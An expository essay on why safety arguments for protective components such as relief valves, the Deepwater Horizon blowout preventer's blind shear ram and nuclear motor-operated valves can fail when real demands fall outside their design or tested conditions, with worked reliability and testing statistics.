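# Safety cases and protective components outside their design conditions

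## What a safety argument assumes about protective components

A protective component is a device, program or procedure that is meant to prevent or limit harm once something else has gone wrong. Examples include the relief valve on a household water heater, the emergency manoeuvre a pilot flies when a collision warning sounds, the shear ram that failed to seal the Deepwater Horizon's oil well in 2010, and the content filter that screens an AI chatbot's answers. Most protective components are idle for nearly all of their working lives. Operators of hazardous systems still base much of their case for safety on these components, and usually assume that they will work as specified when needed.

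### A relief valve and its specification

The spring-operated relief valve is a simple example for introducing the basic terms. *The Effects of Maintenance Actions on the PFDavg* (Bukowski, Goble and colleagues, 2014) describes how a spring presses a disc onto the rim of a nozzle to keep the fluid in. In normal operation the pressure is about 80 to 90 per cent of the "set pressure", at which the force of the fluid overcomes the spring. Above the set pressure, the disc lifts, fluid escapes, the pressure falls and the disc settles back. Each time the pressure rises past the set pressure, the protective component has to act, which is called a *demand*. A leak between demands is a failure, though usually a harmless one, while a valve that stays shut on a demand has failed dangerously. A stuck valve looks the same as a healthy one while the plant runs normally, so the owner has to remove the valve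 every few years and test it on a bench, which engineers call a proof test.

The *specification* states what the component must do and under which conditions, for example that it must open at a certain pressure and pass a certain amount of a particular fluid within certain temperature limits. Those conditions make up the *design range*. The *tested range*, the conditions under which someone has observed the component working, is often smaller. An off-design condition lies outside the design range or, in a weaker sense, inside the design range but outside the tested one. *Control systems*, published by the British safety regulator HSE, defines safety integrity as the probability that a system performs its function "under all stated conditions" within a stated time, so the probability applies only to those conditions. HSE does ask designers to state a wide range of conditions, including excursions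 beyond the plant's safe operating limits.

For a whole plant, the counterpart to the specification is the *design basis*, the set of postulated events that the plant and its protective components must withstand. *Guidance and Examples for Identifying 10 CFR 50.2 Design Bases* (2000), from the nuclear industry's trade association, NEI, reprints the American legal definition, which covers the functions that each component performs and the values "chosen for controlling parameters as reference bounds for design". If a flood wall's design basis is a six-metre flood, that alone does not establish that the wall would withstand a seven-metre one.

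### The simplest risk calculation

One multiplication connects the component to the accident:

accident frequency = demand frequency × probability of failure on demand

The *probability of failure on demand* is the share of demands on which the component fails to do its job. Suppose the pressure in a vessel passes the valve's set pressure once in ten years, and the valve fails on one demand in a thousand. The accident rate is then 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 a year, or one accident in ten thousand years. These numbers are illustrative, but the demand rate is realistic. *Relief valve inspection optimisation*, a consultancy paper from Vysus Group, gives one demand in 10 to 50 years as typical for relief devices.

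The idea was still fresh in 1975, when Mogan, Gray and Stewart (1975), in *Risk Analysis Applied to Flameproofing of Diesel Exhaust Systems*, credited it to de Heer of the Dutch State Mines. De Heer's version also took in how often someone inspects the protective device. Inspection matters because a valve that sticks stays stuck until somebody finds out. If dangerous failures arrive at a constant rate λ and the owner tests every T years, a valve that fails between two tests has been useless for half the interval on average, which gives

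probability of failure on demand ≈ ½ × λ × T

With a test every four years, the figure of one in a thousand requires no more than one dangerous failure in two thousand valve-years.

Real valves fail more often than the example assumes. *Statistical Performance Evaluation of Spring Operated Pressure Relief Valve Reliability Improvements* (Watson, Gross and Harris, 2015) analysed tests of 1,447 used valves from the Savannah River Site, a US government nuclear complex in South Carolina. Fifteen opened only at one and a half times their set pressure or above, the point at which the industry counts a valve as stuck shut. About one valve in a hundred was therefore stuck at the end of a period in service. If the failures arrived evenly over that period, the average is nearer one in two hundred, and the vessel in the example has an accident every two thousand years instead of every ten thousand.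 This estimate is rough, since a valve that opens late may still open before the vessel bursts.

*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) recounts how the same multiplication divided the American nuclear industry. In 1969, E. P. Epler, a consultant to the government's reactor safety committee, applied it to the scram system, which shuts a reactor down fast. Each plant had a disturbance that called for a scram about once a year, and Epler estimated that scrams failed about once in a thousand demands, so a country with a thousand reactors could expect one such failure every year. General Electric, which built reactors, put the chance of failure at less than one in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission, called that estimate "nonsense", and experts in three countries settled on values between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

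Nobody can observe a probability of one in 400 trillion, so it has to come from a model. The dispute was about what the model should include. Epler had allowed for causes that make several redundant parts fail together, such as the manufacturing defect that had disabled the scram relays of a West German reactor.

### Four premises

The multiplication itself is beyond dispute. Whether its result describes the actual plant depends on an argument that engineers seldom write out in full:

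1. The component meets its specification.
2. Real demands fall inside the design range.
3. Tests cover the design range.
4. Components fail independently of one another.

Therefore the calculated risk is the real risk.

The conclusion also requires a correct demand frequency and a specification good enough that a component meeting it will prevent the accident. But the conclusion depends mainly on the four premises, and each can be false even when the calculation looks correct.

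Premise 1 is shaky for relief valves, though it sounds like the safest of the premises. Bukowski and colleagues examined 195 proof tests of one narrow family of valves at Savannah River, a family with an unusually poor record. In thirteen tests, the valve was stuck shut. The investigators traced seven of these failures to the site's own conduct. The site had bought a valve with an unsuitable steel part in two cases, left the valve outdoors without weather protection in one, and kept the valve in service 11 to 15 months past its test date in four. The standard formula excludes such failures because it assumes that the valve is well chosen, correctly installed and serviced on time. With the site's average test interval of 3.8 years, the formula gives a probability of failure on demand of about 0.015 for the other six failures alone and about 0.033 for all thirteen.

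Some valves are already stuck shut when they are installed. *Analysis of Spring Operated Pressure Relief Valve Proof Test Data* (2018) confirms the effect and identifies physical causes for it. In the valve family that Bukowski and colleagues studied, about 0.8 per cent of new valves are stuck shut because steel surfaces adhere to each other, and this share adds almost directly to the probability of failure on demand. If an owner installs these valves without testing them, about eight in a thousand will therefore fail on demand even before any wear.

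Aviation seems to have the opposite problem. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) distinguishes verification, which checks that a product satisfies its specification and safety requirements, from requirements validation, which checks that the safety requirements deal with all the hazards. It claims that every accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of validation, and none from a failure of verification. Its example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers had not dealt with a fault in a single sensor that fed the flight-control software. The claim is sweeping, but if it is even roughly right, premise 1 is nearly secure for aircraft and the danger lies in conditions missing from the requirements. The valves at Savannah River are a reason not to assume that premise 1 is as secure for cheaper equipment.

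Those unlisted conditions are the business of premise 2. Let *q* be the share of demands that fall outside the design range, *p* the probability of failure inside it and *r* the probability of failure outside it. The multiplication then becomes

accident frequency = demand frequency × [(1 − *q*) × *p* + *q* × *r*]

With the earlier numbers, if one demand in a hundred is off-design and the valve is useless there (*r* = 1), the bracket comes to about 0.011. The vessel then has an accident about once in 900 years, eleven times as often as the simple calculation gave. A better valve hardly helps, since even with *p* at zero there is an accident once in a thousand years. The original answer can be trusted only if *q* is known to be well below one in a thousand. At one demand every ten years, a single vessel would take ten thousand years to experience a thousand demands, so this knowledge must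 come from somewhere other than the vessel's own record.

The dependence on operating conditions is even clearer for software, because a program does not wear out. Bishop and Bloomfield (1995), in *The SHIP Safety Case Approach*, attribute its reliability to the number, size and location of its faults and the distribution of its inputs. Changing the inputs can radically change the failure rate, even when the code stays the same.

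Premise 3 concerns where *p* comes from. At Savannah River the staff raise the pressure at the valve's inlet until the valve pops open, and they believe that this comes close to performance in the field. One valve in the records of Bukowski and colleagues shows how a pass can mislead. It opened at 0.94 times its set pressure when new in 2001, at 2.4 times in 2004 and at 3.2 times in 2007. After each of the two late openings it lifted three more times at almost exactly its set pressure, and the 2007 results qualified it to go back into service without being taken apart. The workshop took it apart anyway because of its history, and found that the manufacturer had fitted the wrong spring. The test of the new valve could not have revealed this, presumably because the valve had not yet stood shut for three years.

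The argument needs Premise 4 as soon as the owner adds a second component. If two valves each fail on one demand in a thousand, and they fail independently, both fail on one demand in a million and the vessel has an accident once in ten million years. But if a single cause, such as corrosive fluid or skipped maintenance, leaves both valves disabled on one demand in ten thousand, the vessel has an accident about once in a hundred thousand years. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. HSE tells designers to look for it wherever protective systems share power supplies, wiring routes, rooms, maintenance procedures or staff.

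Premises 2 and 4 are also connected, because a condition outside one valve's design range is also outside that of an identical second valve. If one demand in a hundred is off-design, adding the second valve reduces the accident frequency only from about once in 900 years to about once in 1,000 years.

### Design-basis thinking and the three methods

Design-basis thinking developed around American reactors early in the Cold War, largely because engineers lacked figures for the probability of an accident. Wellock writes that in 1950 the committee overseeing the Hanford reactors said that proof of a one-in-a-million chance of disaster would dispel its worries. General Electric, which ran the site, had too little operating experience and computing power to provide that proof. Safety rested instead on postulated accidents, conservative design and several layers of defence. The US nuclear regulator,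 the NRC, describes one product of this approach, the "maximum credible accident", as the credible accident that would expose the public to the most radiation. Evaluations of it generally assumed a substantial meltdown of the core. They also assumed that the last protective component, the containment building, would work, staying intact and leaking only at its design rate.

In 1966, reviewers recognised that this assumption might fail for the new, larger reactors, because a molten core might breach the containment. Regulators could no longer argue that a severe release was impossible, only that it was very improbable. In 1967, the British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer proposed replacing the chosen worst cases with a full range of events, each with a probability and consequences.

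Bell Labs had already devised a tool for computing such probabilities, the *fault tree*, in 1962 for the US ballistic missile programme. A fault tree is a logic diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. With failure data for the parts, engineers can also use it to calculate the accident's probability. The Reactor Safety Study, which Norman Rasmussen of MIT led for the Atomic Energy Commission, applied fault trees to entire power reactors. Its 1974 draft put the overall accident probability at one in 17,000, much higher than the one in a million that officials were used to. Small leaks, human error and common-cause events contributed more to this probability than the large accidents that reactors were designed to withstand. Critics found serious flaws in the study's calculations, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly rejected it in 1979,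 but the accident at Three Mile Island that year restored much of its credibility.

A *margin analysis* measures how far the load on a component lies below the load at which it fails, judged against the uncertainty in both. Nuclear regulation makes such margins part of the design basis. *10 CFR 50 App A*, which contains the general design criteria for American nuclear plants, requires designers to consider the most severe natural events on record for a site and its surroundings, "with sufficient margin" for the limits of the record. IAEA's *SSR 2/1 (Rev. 1)* (2024) goes further, requiring margins large enough to avoid *cliff edges*, points at which a small change in conditions causes a large loss of protection. For the items ultimately needed to prevent a large release, it requires margins even against hazards more severe than the design basis.

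According to Bishop and Bloomfield, the *safety case* also grew out of the nuclear industry and had become familiar in many others by 1995. For example, British rules that implemented the European directive on major industrial hazards required operators to report on their dangerous substances, their installation, its management and its potential for major accidents. A safety case is a document that presents a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is adequately safe "for a given application in a given environment". Bishop and Bloomfield allow a claim to be supported by facts, lower-level claims and assumptions. They say the argument needs assumptions, though these may not always hold in the real world, and they want the writer of a safety case to make them explicit. Premises 1 to 4 are among these assumptions.

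## When a component meets its specification and still fails to protect

Premise 2 is that real demands fall inside the design range. To check this for a particular component, engineers have to compare the tested range (T) and the design range (D) with the conditions that occur when the component has to act (C).

In the best case, the conditions of real demands (C) lie inside the tested conditions (T), which lie inside the design conditions (D), so every real demand resembles some earlier test. A demand is off-design in the strict sense if its conditions lie outside D, and in a weaker sense if they lie inside D but outside T. Most conditions combine several quantities, such as pressure, temperature, load and position, and a single quantity can take the combination out of range.

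What the component can physically do is a separate matter. A specification is a promise about a piece of hardware, and the hardware may do better or worse than the promise. When a protective component fails to protect, there are four possibilities, shown here for a relief valve:

| Kind of failure | State of the component | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdown | Damaged, worn or wrongly built | Any | Rust holds the disc shut |
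| Untested condition | Undamaged, passes its tests | Inside D, outside T | The specification covers hot steam, the bench test uses cold air, and the disc jams in hot steam |
| Outside the specification | Meets its specification | Outside D | A runaway chemical reaction produces twice the flow that the valve can pass |
| Wrong specification | Meets its specification | Outside D, but part of the job | The same reaction, in a vessel whose owner fitted the valve to cope with runaway reactions |

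The runaway reaction appears twice because the same event can be either a misuse of a good valve or a correct use of a badly specified one. Which it is depends on the job the owner gave the valve, which T, D and C do not include. The owner corrects a misuse by keeping such reactions out of the vessel, and a bad specification by buying a different valve.

### The Deepwater Horizon's last barrier

On 20 April 2010, the crew of the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon was closing up the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico so that a production facility could use it later. The cement at the bottom had not sealed the well, and the crew had misread the pressure test that should have shown this. As they replaced heavy drilling mud with lighter seawater, oil and gas began to flow in. The crew noticed about 50 minutes later, when mud came up onto the rig. Eleven people died in the explosions and fire, and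 the rig sank two days later.

A blowout preventer sat on top of the well on the seabed. The National Academies' *Blowout Preventer System* (2012) describes it as a stack of sealing devices 57 feet tall, weighing about 400 tons. The drill pipe ran down through the middle. Two annular preventers, which are thick rubber rings, could squeeze shut around the pipe. Several pipe rams could also close around it by pressing steel-backed rubber against it from two sides. Only the *blind shear ram* could cut the pipe and then seal the whole opening.

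The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) reconstructs what happened next. At about 9.43 p.m. the crew closed the upper annular preventer, but it leaked. At about 9.47 they closed a pipe ram, which sealed the well, but gas had already passed the preventer and was rising to the rig, where it exploded two minutes later. Someone on the bridge pressed the emergency disconnect button, but it had no effect. Two automatic systems could still close the blind shear ram. The "deadman" does so when the preventer loses electrical power, communication and hydraulic pressure, and the "autoshear" does so when the upper part of the preventer breaks away. A remotely operated submarine triggered the autoshear on 22 April. One of the two systems closed the ram, but the well kept flowing.

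The National Academies judged that a working ram would probably not have saved the eleven people who died, because the gas was already above it. A working ram might have saved the rig, and it would have kept the spill small.

### How the ram cuts and seals

The ram has two steel blocks, one with a straight blade and one with a V-shaped blade, which hydraulic pistons drive towards each other from opposite sides of the bore. The blades crush the pipe flat, then tear it apart. The well is sealed only when the blades have moved past each other and reached the rubber packers on the far side. If anything stops the blocks before they close fully, the well leaks, even if the blades have cut the pipe.

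On paper, the ram in the Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer had more than enough force to cut the 5½-inch pipe then inside it. According to the *Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer Failure Analysis Report* (2014), which Engineering Services wrote for the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the manufacturer, Cameron, put the hydraulic pressure needed at 2,857 pounds per square inch (psi). The supply went up to 4,000 psi, 40 per cent more.

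For most of the drilling, the ram had no such reserve. From February to early April 2010, the crew used a stronger 6⅝-inch pipe, for which Cameron's formula required about 4,400 psi at that depth. The rig's 2001 manual listed this pipe as one the ram could cut, and the ram did cut it in 2003, but Cameron revised its ratings in 2007 and 2008. The revision shrank D although the steel stayed the same, so the 2003 test now fell outside the design range. Transocean, which owned the rig, planned to cut the pipe first with a stronger ram that could not seal, move the stump out of the way, and then close the blind shear ram. Neither automatic system could carry out this sequence. For two months, an accident that cut the rig off from the well would have required the ram to work outside its specification.

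On 20 April the smaller pipe was in place, and its size and strength were within the design range, but its position was not. When investigators examined the preventer on shore, they found that the pipe had stood about 1.2 inches from the wall of a bore almost 19 inches wide. The blades did not span the full width of the bore, so part of the pipe lay beyond their edges and was trapped between the flat faces of the two blocks. The crushed metal held the blocks apart and kept the seals from meeting.

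The 40 per cent reserve allowed for strong pipe but did not protect against off-centre pipe, and more hydraulic power would hardly have helped. In the simulation that the U.S. Chemical Safety Board commissioned, cutting the off-centre pipe took no more pressure than cutting a centred one, but the seals were still apart at 5,480 psi, where the engineers stopped the simulation. A separate model by DNV, the risk-management company that examined the preventer for the US government, gave essentially the same result up to 5,280 psi.

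### Why the pipe was off-centre

All the main investigations agree that the pipe had buckled, meaning it had bowed sideways between two points that held it in place, but they disagree about the cause.

DNV's explanation was that oil and gas flowing from the well pushed the pipe upwards until one of its thick joints jammed under the closed annular preventer, and the pipe below the joint bowed outwards. DNV calculated that bowing the pipe took a load of about 113,000 pounds.

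The National Academies doubted that the flow could push so hard. After the explosion the pipe was open at both ends, so the well could not lift it like a piston. By their calculation, the weight of the pipe below the preventer and the pressure of the fluid inside it held the pipe down with about 114,000 pounds of force. The flow would have had to overcome that force before it compressed the pipe at all, so the total lift needed would have been almost 230,000 pounds. They thought it more plausible that the damaged rig was no longer holding up the pipe, so that some 135,000 pounds of steel pressed down from above.

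The U.S. Chemical Safety Board considers the weight theory unlikely but cannot rule it out. Weight from above compresses a pipe only if something below stops it from sliding down. The closed pipe ram would have had to hold the pipe with about 178,000 pounds of friction, whereas anecdotes from the field suggest 10,000 to 30,000 pounds. Engineering Services found no published measurements, and BP and Cameron did not supply the data that the board asked for.

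Its own explanation is the pressure inside the pipe. No pipe is perfectly straight, and where it curves, the wall on the outside of the curve is slightly longer than the wall on the inside. Internal pressure therefore acts on a larger area on the outside and bends the pipe further. If the pressure is high enough, it overcomes the pipe's stiffness and the pipe buckles, even when nothing is squeezing its ends. Engineers combine both influences in one quantity:

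effective compression = axial compression + (inside pressure × inside area) − (outside pressure × outside area)

The areas are those of circles with the pipe's inner and outer diameters, here about 17.9 and 23.8 square inches. The board's engineers estimated that the pressure at the time of the explosion was about 8,090 psi inside the pipe and 1,200 psi outside, which gives a net pressure term of about 117,000 pounds. Subtracting the roughly 11,600 pounds of tension still in the pipe leaves an effective compression of about 105,000 pounds.

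Whether this was enough depends on the length of pipe that was free to bow. The classical formula for the buckling of a column is

critical load = π² × E × I / (k × L)²

where E is the stiffness of the steel, I depends on the pipe's cross-section, L is the free length and k depends on how firmly the ends are held. If the crew had closed only the middle pipe ram, the free length was 31.2 feet and the formula gives about 80,000 pounds. A more detailed computer model gave 75,000. If they had also closed the upper pipe ram, the free length was 27.1 feet and the critical load rises to between 107,000 and 114,000 pounds, depending on the model. The estimated load of 105,000 pounds is well above the threshold in the first case and just below it in the second.

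The board's explanation therefore depends on the crew having closed only the middle ram. DNV had found both rams closed and concluded that the crew had closed both. In Engineering Services' model, the pipe moves less than 3.5 inches off-centre at the blades with both rams closed, and about 5 inches with only the middle ram closed. The marks on the recovered parts indicate 5.5 inches. The firm believes that water pressure closed the upper ram later. The closer match with only the middle ram closed is decent evidence, though it comes from the same modelling as the theory it supports.

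The cause of the buckling matters for premise 2 because it determines how often a ram will close on a bowed pipe. DNV's explanation requires a violent flow, and the National Academies' explanation requires a rig that has lost its hold on the pipe. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's explanation requires only high pressure in a closed well, and every crew tries to close the well when gas enters. The pressure built up because the pipe ram had worked. At least in a high-pressure well, a crew could therefore shut in the well in time and still have a bowed pipe in front of the blades. Engineers already knew this effect from pipelines, well casings and risers, but Engineering Services found no publication that had applied it to the pipe in a blowout preventer.

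A second protective component in the stack could similarly have kept the ram from cutting the pipe. If the annular preventer had sealed as intended, the ram would have had to close against about 8,550 psi of well pressure. The hydraulic supply was not designed for that, because it was common to assume that the annular preventers would be open. The board calculated that the ram could not then have cut even a perfectly centred pipe.

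### Broken parts in the same device

The preventer also had defects. Either of its two control units, the blue pod and the yellow pod, could trigger the deadman on its own. In the blue pod, faulty wiring had drained a 27-volt battery, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that the pod was inoperable on the day of the accident.

The yellow pod had a different wiring fault. To close the ram, an electrically operated valve had to open. Either of its two coils could open it alone, but their wiring made their magnetic fields oppose each other, so the valve would stay shut if both were switched on. But one coil depended on a 9-volt battery that was almost flat and had probably stopped working in the cold at the seabed. The other coil then worked unopposed, and the valve opened.

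The board bases this on tests after the accident. When examiners first ran the deadman sequence on the yellow pod, the ram closed after a delay. In two further runs it closed at once, which fits a battery that died during the first run. When the board miswired a similar valve and cut the power to one coil, the valve opened. If this reconstruction is right, two faults cancelled each other out, the deadman closed the ram within minutes of the explosion, and the ram failed because the pipe had bowed.

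The National Academies thought it more likely that the deadman had failed and that the ram closed only on 22 April. They argued that the pipe was the only remaining path for the oil, so a ram that crushed it on the first evening should have weakened the fire for a while, but witnesses saw it grow. They did not have the results of the later electrical tests. The board's account explains the growing fire, because a ram that tore open a pipe holding back the well would have given the oil a new way out.

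The National Academies considered the state of the electronics moot if the ram would have failed to seal the well no matter when it closed. Their own theory of the buckling makes that condition doubtful. If weight from above bent the pipe, it did so only after the rig lost its hold on the pipe, and witnesses saw the equipment that carried the pipe fall about half an hour after the explosion. That equipment may have lost its load earlier, but a deadman that worked at once might have closed the ram on a straight pipe. In that case, the faulty electronics and the off-design condition caused the failure together, because the electronics kept the ram open until the pipe was out of position.

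The multiplication in the previous section assumes that a failed component does nothing, so the demand becomes an accident. On the board's account, the blind shear ram may have done something worse. If the pipe ram had sealed the well before the blind shear ram punctured the pipe, the emergency system reopened a well that the crew had just closed. A probability of failure on demand does not account for the harm a component can do by acting outside its design range.

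Other parts of the stack, such as the annular preventer, are harder to classify. The National Academies suspected that the annular preventer was worn, because a month earlier the crew had dragged about 48 pipe joints through it while it was closed and had apparently not tested it afterwards. Engineering Services blamed the fast flow, which it believes eroded the rubber as the preventer closed. Failure from wear would be a breakdown, while failure from the fast flow would be an off-design failure. It may have been both if the rubber was already worn when the preventer closed on the fast flow.

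The pipe ram, by contrast, worked in conditions where nobody is known to have tested it. It closed on a flow of roughly 30 barrels a minute and held a pressure difference of about 8,000 psi. Its seal also failed in the following weeks, probably from heat. The ram was sound but outside its specification, since BP put the temperature inside the preventer at 180 to 220 °F and Cameron's rating ended at 180 °F.

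### What the shear tests had covered

In 2002, eight years before the accident, the US offshore regulator commissioned a study of whether shear rams could cut the pipe that rigs were actually using. According to the National Academies, the consultancy West Engineering Services looked at fourteen cases and found shear tests for only seven. Five of the seven preventers cut and sealed the pipe in the workshop. At the depth of the planned well, higher pressure pushes against the closing blades. When West accounted for this pressure, three of the six preventers it counted passed.

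Samples of six and seven are very small. Three successes in six attempts are statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12 to 88 per cent, so the data don't establish the National Academies' reading that the rate was "no better than 50 percent". The figures are still informative, because the industry believed that rams succeeded close to 99 per cent of the time. At a 99 per cent success rate, three failures in six attempts would occur in about two of every 100,000 such samples.

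DNV based the 99 per cent figure in its 2009 study on the hours preventers were out of service as a share of the hours they were installed. The figure shows how often a preventer was broken, not what happens when its blades meet a pipe. The same study gave a preventer with two blind shear rams an almost 70 per cent chance of sealing a well.

Even West's lower figure covered only part of the problem. Its report describes rams that "sheared and sealed", but the National Academies note that the study addressed only the cutting and left out the pressure difference across a ram as it seals. The test conditions were also favorable. Testers worked at the surface, took care not to bend the pipe, and left the cut-off lower end free to drop out of the way. Rams appear to have been tested only on pipe in tension, which is easier to cut and whose ends spring apart, clearing the path for the seals. Pipe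 in compression presses on the blades and can jam between them.

Cameron had also never tried to cut off-centre pipe, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, and the industry's standards did not mention the possibility. If the board is right about the buckling, adding a test with compressed pipe would not have reproduced the conditions at Macondo, because the pipe there was still in slight tension when it bowed. The test would also have needed to include the pressure inside the pipe. Engineers who widen T one variable at a time can easily overlook such a combination. The buckling is also a cliff edge, because in both DNV's and the board's models the pipe hardly moves below the critical load and then swings far to the side with a small further increase.

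### Whether an emergency can be off-design

Transocean said the preventer had "functioned as designed" and that conditions had exceeded its design parameters. The National Academies called the ram's design faulty and found that the industry had neither designed nor tested the preventer for the conditions that most likely existed when the crew needed it.

Transocean's argument had some merit. Nobody has shown that the ram was defective, Cameron's rating applied to centred pipe, and a preventer works best when the crew closes it early. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board also says that a blowout in full flow may exceed what a preventer can stop, so its success depends on people noticing the danger in time. The people at Macondo did not notice it in time. Cameron also could not easily have designed for a buckling mechanism that nobody had yet described in a preventer.

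These points carry less weight because the ram is an emergency device, and the event that triggers it tends to remove the conditions it needs. The ram was specified for a pipe that hangs in tension with no thick joint between the blades, and someone on the rig has to create those conditions by measuring, lifting and holding the pipe. The deadman acts only when the preventer has lost its power, communication and hydraulic supply, which usually means that the rig is in serious trouble. The National Academies observe that nobody can adjust the pipe's position or tension at that point.

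The previous section's *q*, the share of demands outside the design range, has to be counted over the demands that the component exists to meet. Suppose a ram fails once in a hundred controlled closings, but in half of all deadman closings the pipe has lost its tension and the ram cannot seal. The ram then fails in just over half of these emergencies, although every workshop test supports the figure of one in a hundred. These numbers are invented, but one part of *q* is easy to estimate. Thick joints make up 5 to 8 per cent of a drill pipe's length, and a ram like the one at Macondo could not cut them. If the pipe stops at a random height, a single ram fails in at least 5 to 8 per cent of emergencies, however well Cameron builds it.

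Most of this was foreseeable. In 1979, a well belonging to the Mexican company Pemex released 3.3 million barrels of oil after the crew closed the shear rams on pipe that was too thick for them. In 1999, tubing lying across the blind rams of a well in the Gulf of Mexico kept them from stopping the flow. Transocean wrote in its own 2008 guidance that rams cut best when the pipe is stationary and in tension. Cameron and Transocean may be excused for not foreseeing the effect of internal pressure, but they should have foreseen that a burning rig can lose its hold on the pipe. On this evidence, the blind shear ram belongs in the last row of the table because its specification was wrong for its job.

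Transocean's statement about the ram can therefore be true even though the safety argument is false. An emergency device may have limits, but the argument that relies on it must account for them, and this one did not. BP and Transocean both required two barriers against a blowout during various phases of the work, and both counted an open preventer as one of them, assuming that the crew or the automatic systems could close it. Transocean's 2003 hazard assessment listed component failure as a danger to the preventer and declared the remaining risks tolerable. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, it did not address the possibility that a fully working preventer might face conditions beyond its design.

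The National Academies asked for preventers that always have a cuttable stretch of pipe in front of at least one ram, that can cut and seal under every load from the pipe and the well, and that have been shown to do so in independent tests under the most demanding emergency conditions. In 2001 the Norwegian research institute SINTEF had recommended a second blind shear ram, at a different height, for deepwater wells. This meets the first requirement, even if neither ram can cut a joint, as long as the rams are spaced so that they cannot both face one. It does not meet the second requirement if both rams have the same narrow blades and the pipe is bowed at both heights.

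## What tests inside the design range show about performance outside it

Premise 3 is that tests cover the design range. At Macondo they did not, since West Engineering had found shear tests for only seven of its fourteen cases. More tests reduce uncertainty only about the conditions they sample, as a short calculation shows.

### The statistics of a clean test record

Suppose an engineer tests a component 3,000 times and it never fails. If its true probability of failure on demand were one in a thousand, the chance of 3,000 successes in a row would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A higher failure probability would make such a run even less likely. The engineer can therefore state, with 95 per cent confidence, that the component fails on at most about one demand in a thousand. For *n* tests without a failure, the bound follows from

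(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and that their conditions are a random sample of those under which real demands occur. If the engineer tests a relief valve 3,000 times with cold air, the bound applies only to demands with cold air.

Now suppose that 1 per cent of real demands lie outside the tested range, and that nobody knows how the component behaves there. The engineer then has to allow for the possibility that it always fails there, and the first section's formula for off-design demands gives

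upper bound = 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.011

The bound has risen from 0.1 per cent to 1.1 per cent. Another 27,000 clean tests of the old kind would lower it only to 1.01 per cent. Thirty clean tests drawn from the neglected 1 per cent of demands would do far more. They limit the failure probability there to about 10 per cent, and the overall bound becomes

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.002

Combining two 95 per cent bounds reduces the overall confidence somewhat, but restoring it to 95 per cent raises the result only to 0.24 per cent. It is harder to know that the neglected share is 1 per cent rather than 10 per cent.

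When the required reliability is very high, demonstrating it by testing would take too long to be practical, even if the tests matched real demands perfectly. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini make this argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Their main example is flight-critical aircraft software, which is supposed to fail less than once in a billion hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so even a thousand copies running in parallel would need more than a century to accumulate that much operating time.

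Littlewood and Strigini also put the point in Bayesian terms, in which a tester starts with a prior belief and updates it as results come in. A tester who starts with no strong opinion and then sees *n* successes should expect the next *m* demands to pass without a failure with a probability of about

n / (n + m)

When *m* equals *n*, this is one half, so after 3,000 clean tests the chance that the next 3,000 demands also go well is only about even. Anyone who claims a billion safe hours after a few thousand hours of testing must have believed nearly as much before the test began. That belief has to rest on something else, such as careful development, experience with similar products or a mathematical proof. Littlewood and Strigini thought none of these could support so strong a claim. They accepted that the software might be as reliable as required without anyone being able to know it.

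Most valves and pumps need a failure probability closer to one in a thousand, which testing can demonstrate. The main problem for them is whether the tests cover all the relevant conditions. Two programmes in the nuclear industry later tested equipment in conditions that routine tests had left out, and they produced opposite results.

### Motor-operated valves and pipe breaks

In a boiling-water reactor, several pipes carry steam or hot water out of the containment building. If one of them breaks outside, a valve has to close against the escaping flow. An electric motor closes the valve by pushing a wedge-shaped gate across the pipe. A torque switch protects the parts from excessive force by stopping the motor when the resistance reaches a set value. If the flow resists the gate more than the designers expected, the switch stops the motor while the valve is still partly open.

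The routine test did not include any such resistance. According to the NRC's *Safety-Related Motor-Operated Valve Testing and Surveillance* (Generic Letter 89-10, 1989), plant staff opened and closed each valve "usually without fluid pressure or flow in the lines" and timed the movement. This exercises the valve and can reveal wear. But the design basis required some of these valves to close against the largest postulated break in their pipe, so the design range included a condition that the routine test did not cover.

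An equation was supposed to bridge the gap. Scarbrough (1994), in *Motor-Operated Valve Problems in the United States*, describes how manufacturers calculated the thrust that a gate valve needs:

thrust = (pressure difference × disc area × friction factor) + (system pressure × stem area) + packing load

The stem is the rod that moves the disc, and the packing is the seal around it. The first term is the force needed to slide the disc while the flow presses it against its seat. With an illustrative disc area of 50 square inches and pressure difference of 1,000 psi, a friction factor of 0.3 gives 15,000 pounds for this term and a factor of 0.5 gives 25,000.

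The Idaho National Engineering Laboratory tested the equation for the NRC. In 1988 its engineers closed two 6-inch valves against high-pressure hot water at a laboratory in Alabama. In 1989 they tested three 6-inch and three 10-inch valves in West Germany, in normal flow and in "blowdown" flow like that from a broken pipe. They chose the motors and switch settings so that every valve should close whatever the equation predicted. The results of the blowdown tests, as NRC (1990) reported them, were:

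| Valve | Pressure difference (psi) | Fluid | Thrust needed to close (pounds) | Tests in which a factor of 0.5 was enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-inch Anchor/Darling | 900–990 | Hot water | 20,000 to over 23,000 | 0 of 2 |
| 6-inch Velan | 600–1,300 | Hot water, cold water, steam | 9,000–16,000 | 3 of 7 |
| 6-inch Walworth | 920–1,300 | Hot water | 9,000–15,000 | 3 of 3 |
| 10-inch Anchor/Darling | 750 | Steam | 29,000 | 0 of 1 |
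| 10-inch Powell | 800–1,040 | Steam | 28,000–29,000 | 2 of 2 |
| 10-inch Velan | 990–1,400 | Steam | 33,000–40,000 | 0 of 3 |

A factor of 0.3 was too low in all eighteen tests, and a factor of 0.5 was too low in ten. The 6-inch Anchor/Darling valve did not close completely in 1989, because its torque switch stopped the motor first. The hot water and steam were mostly between 500 and 590 °F.

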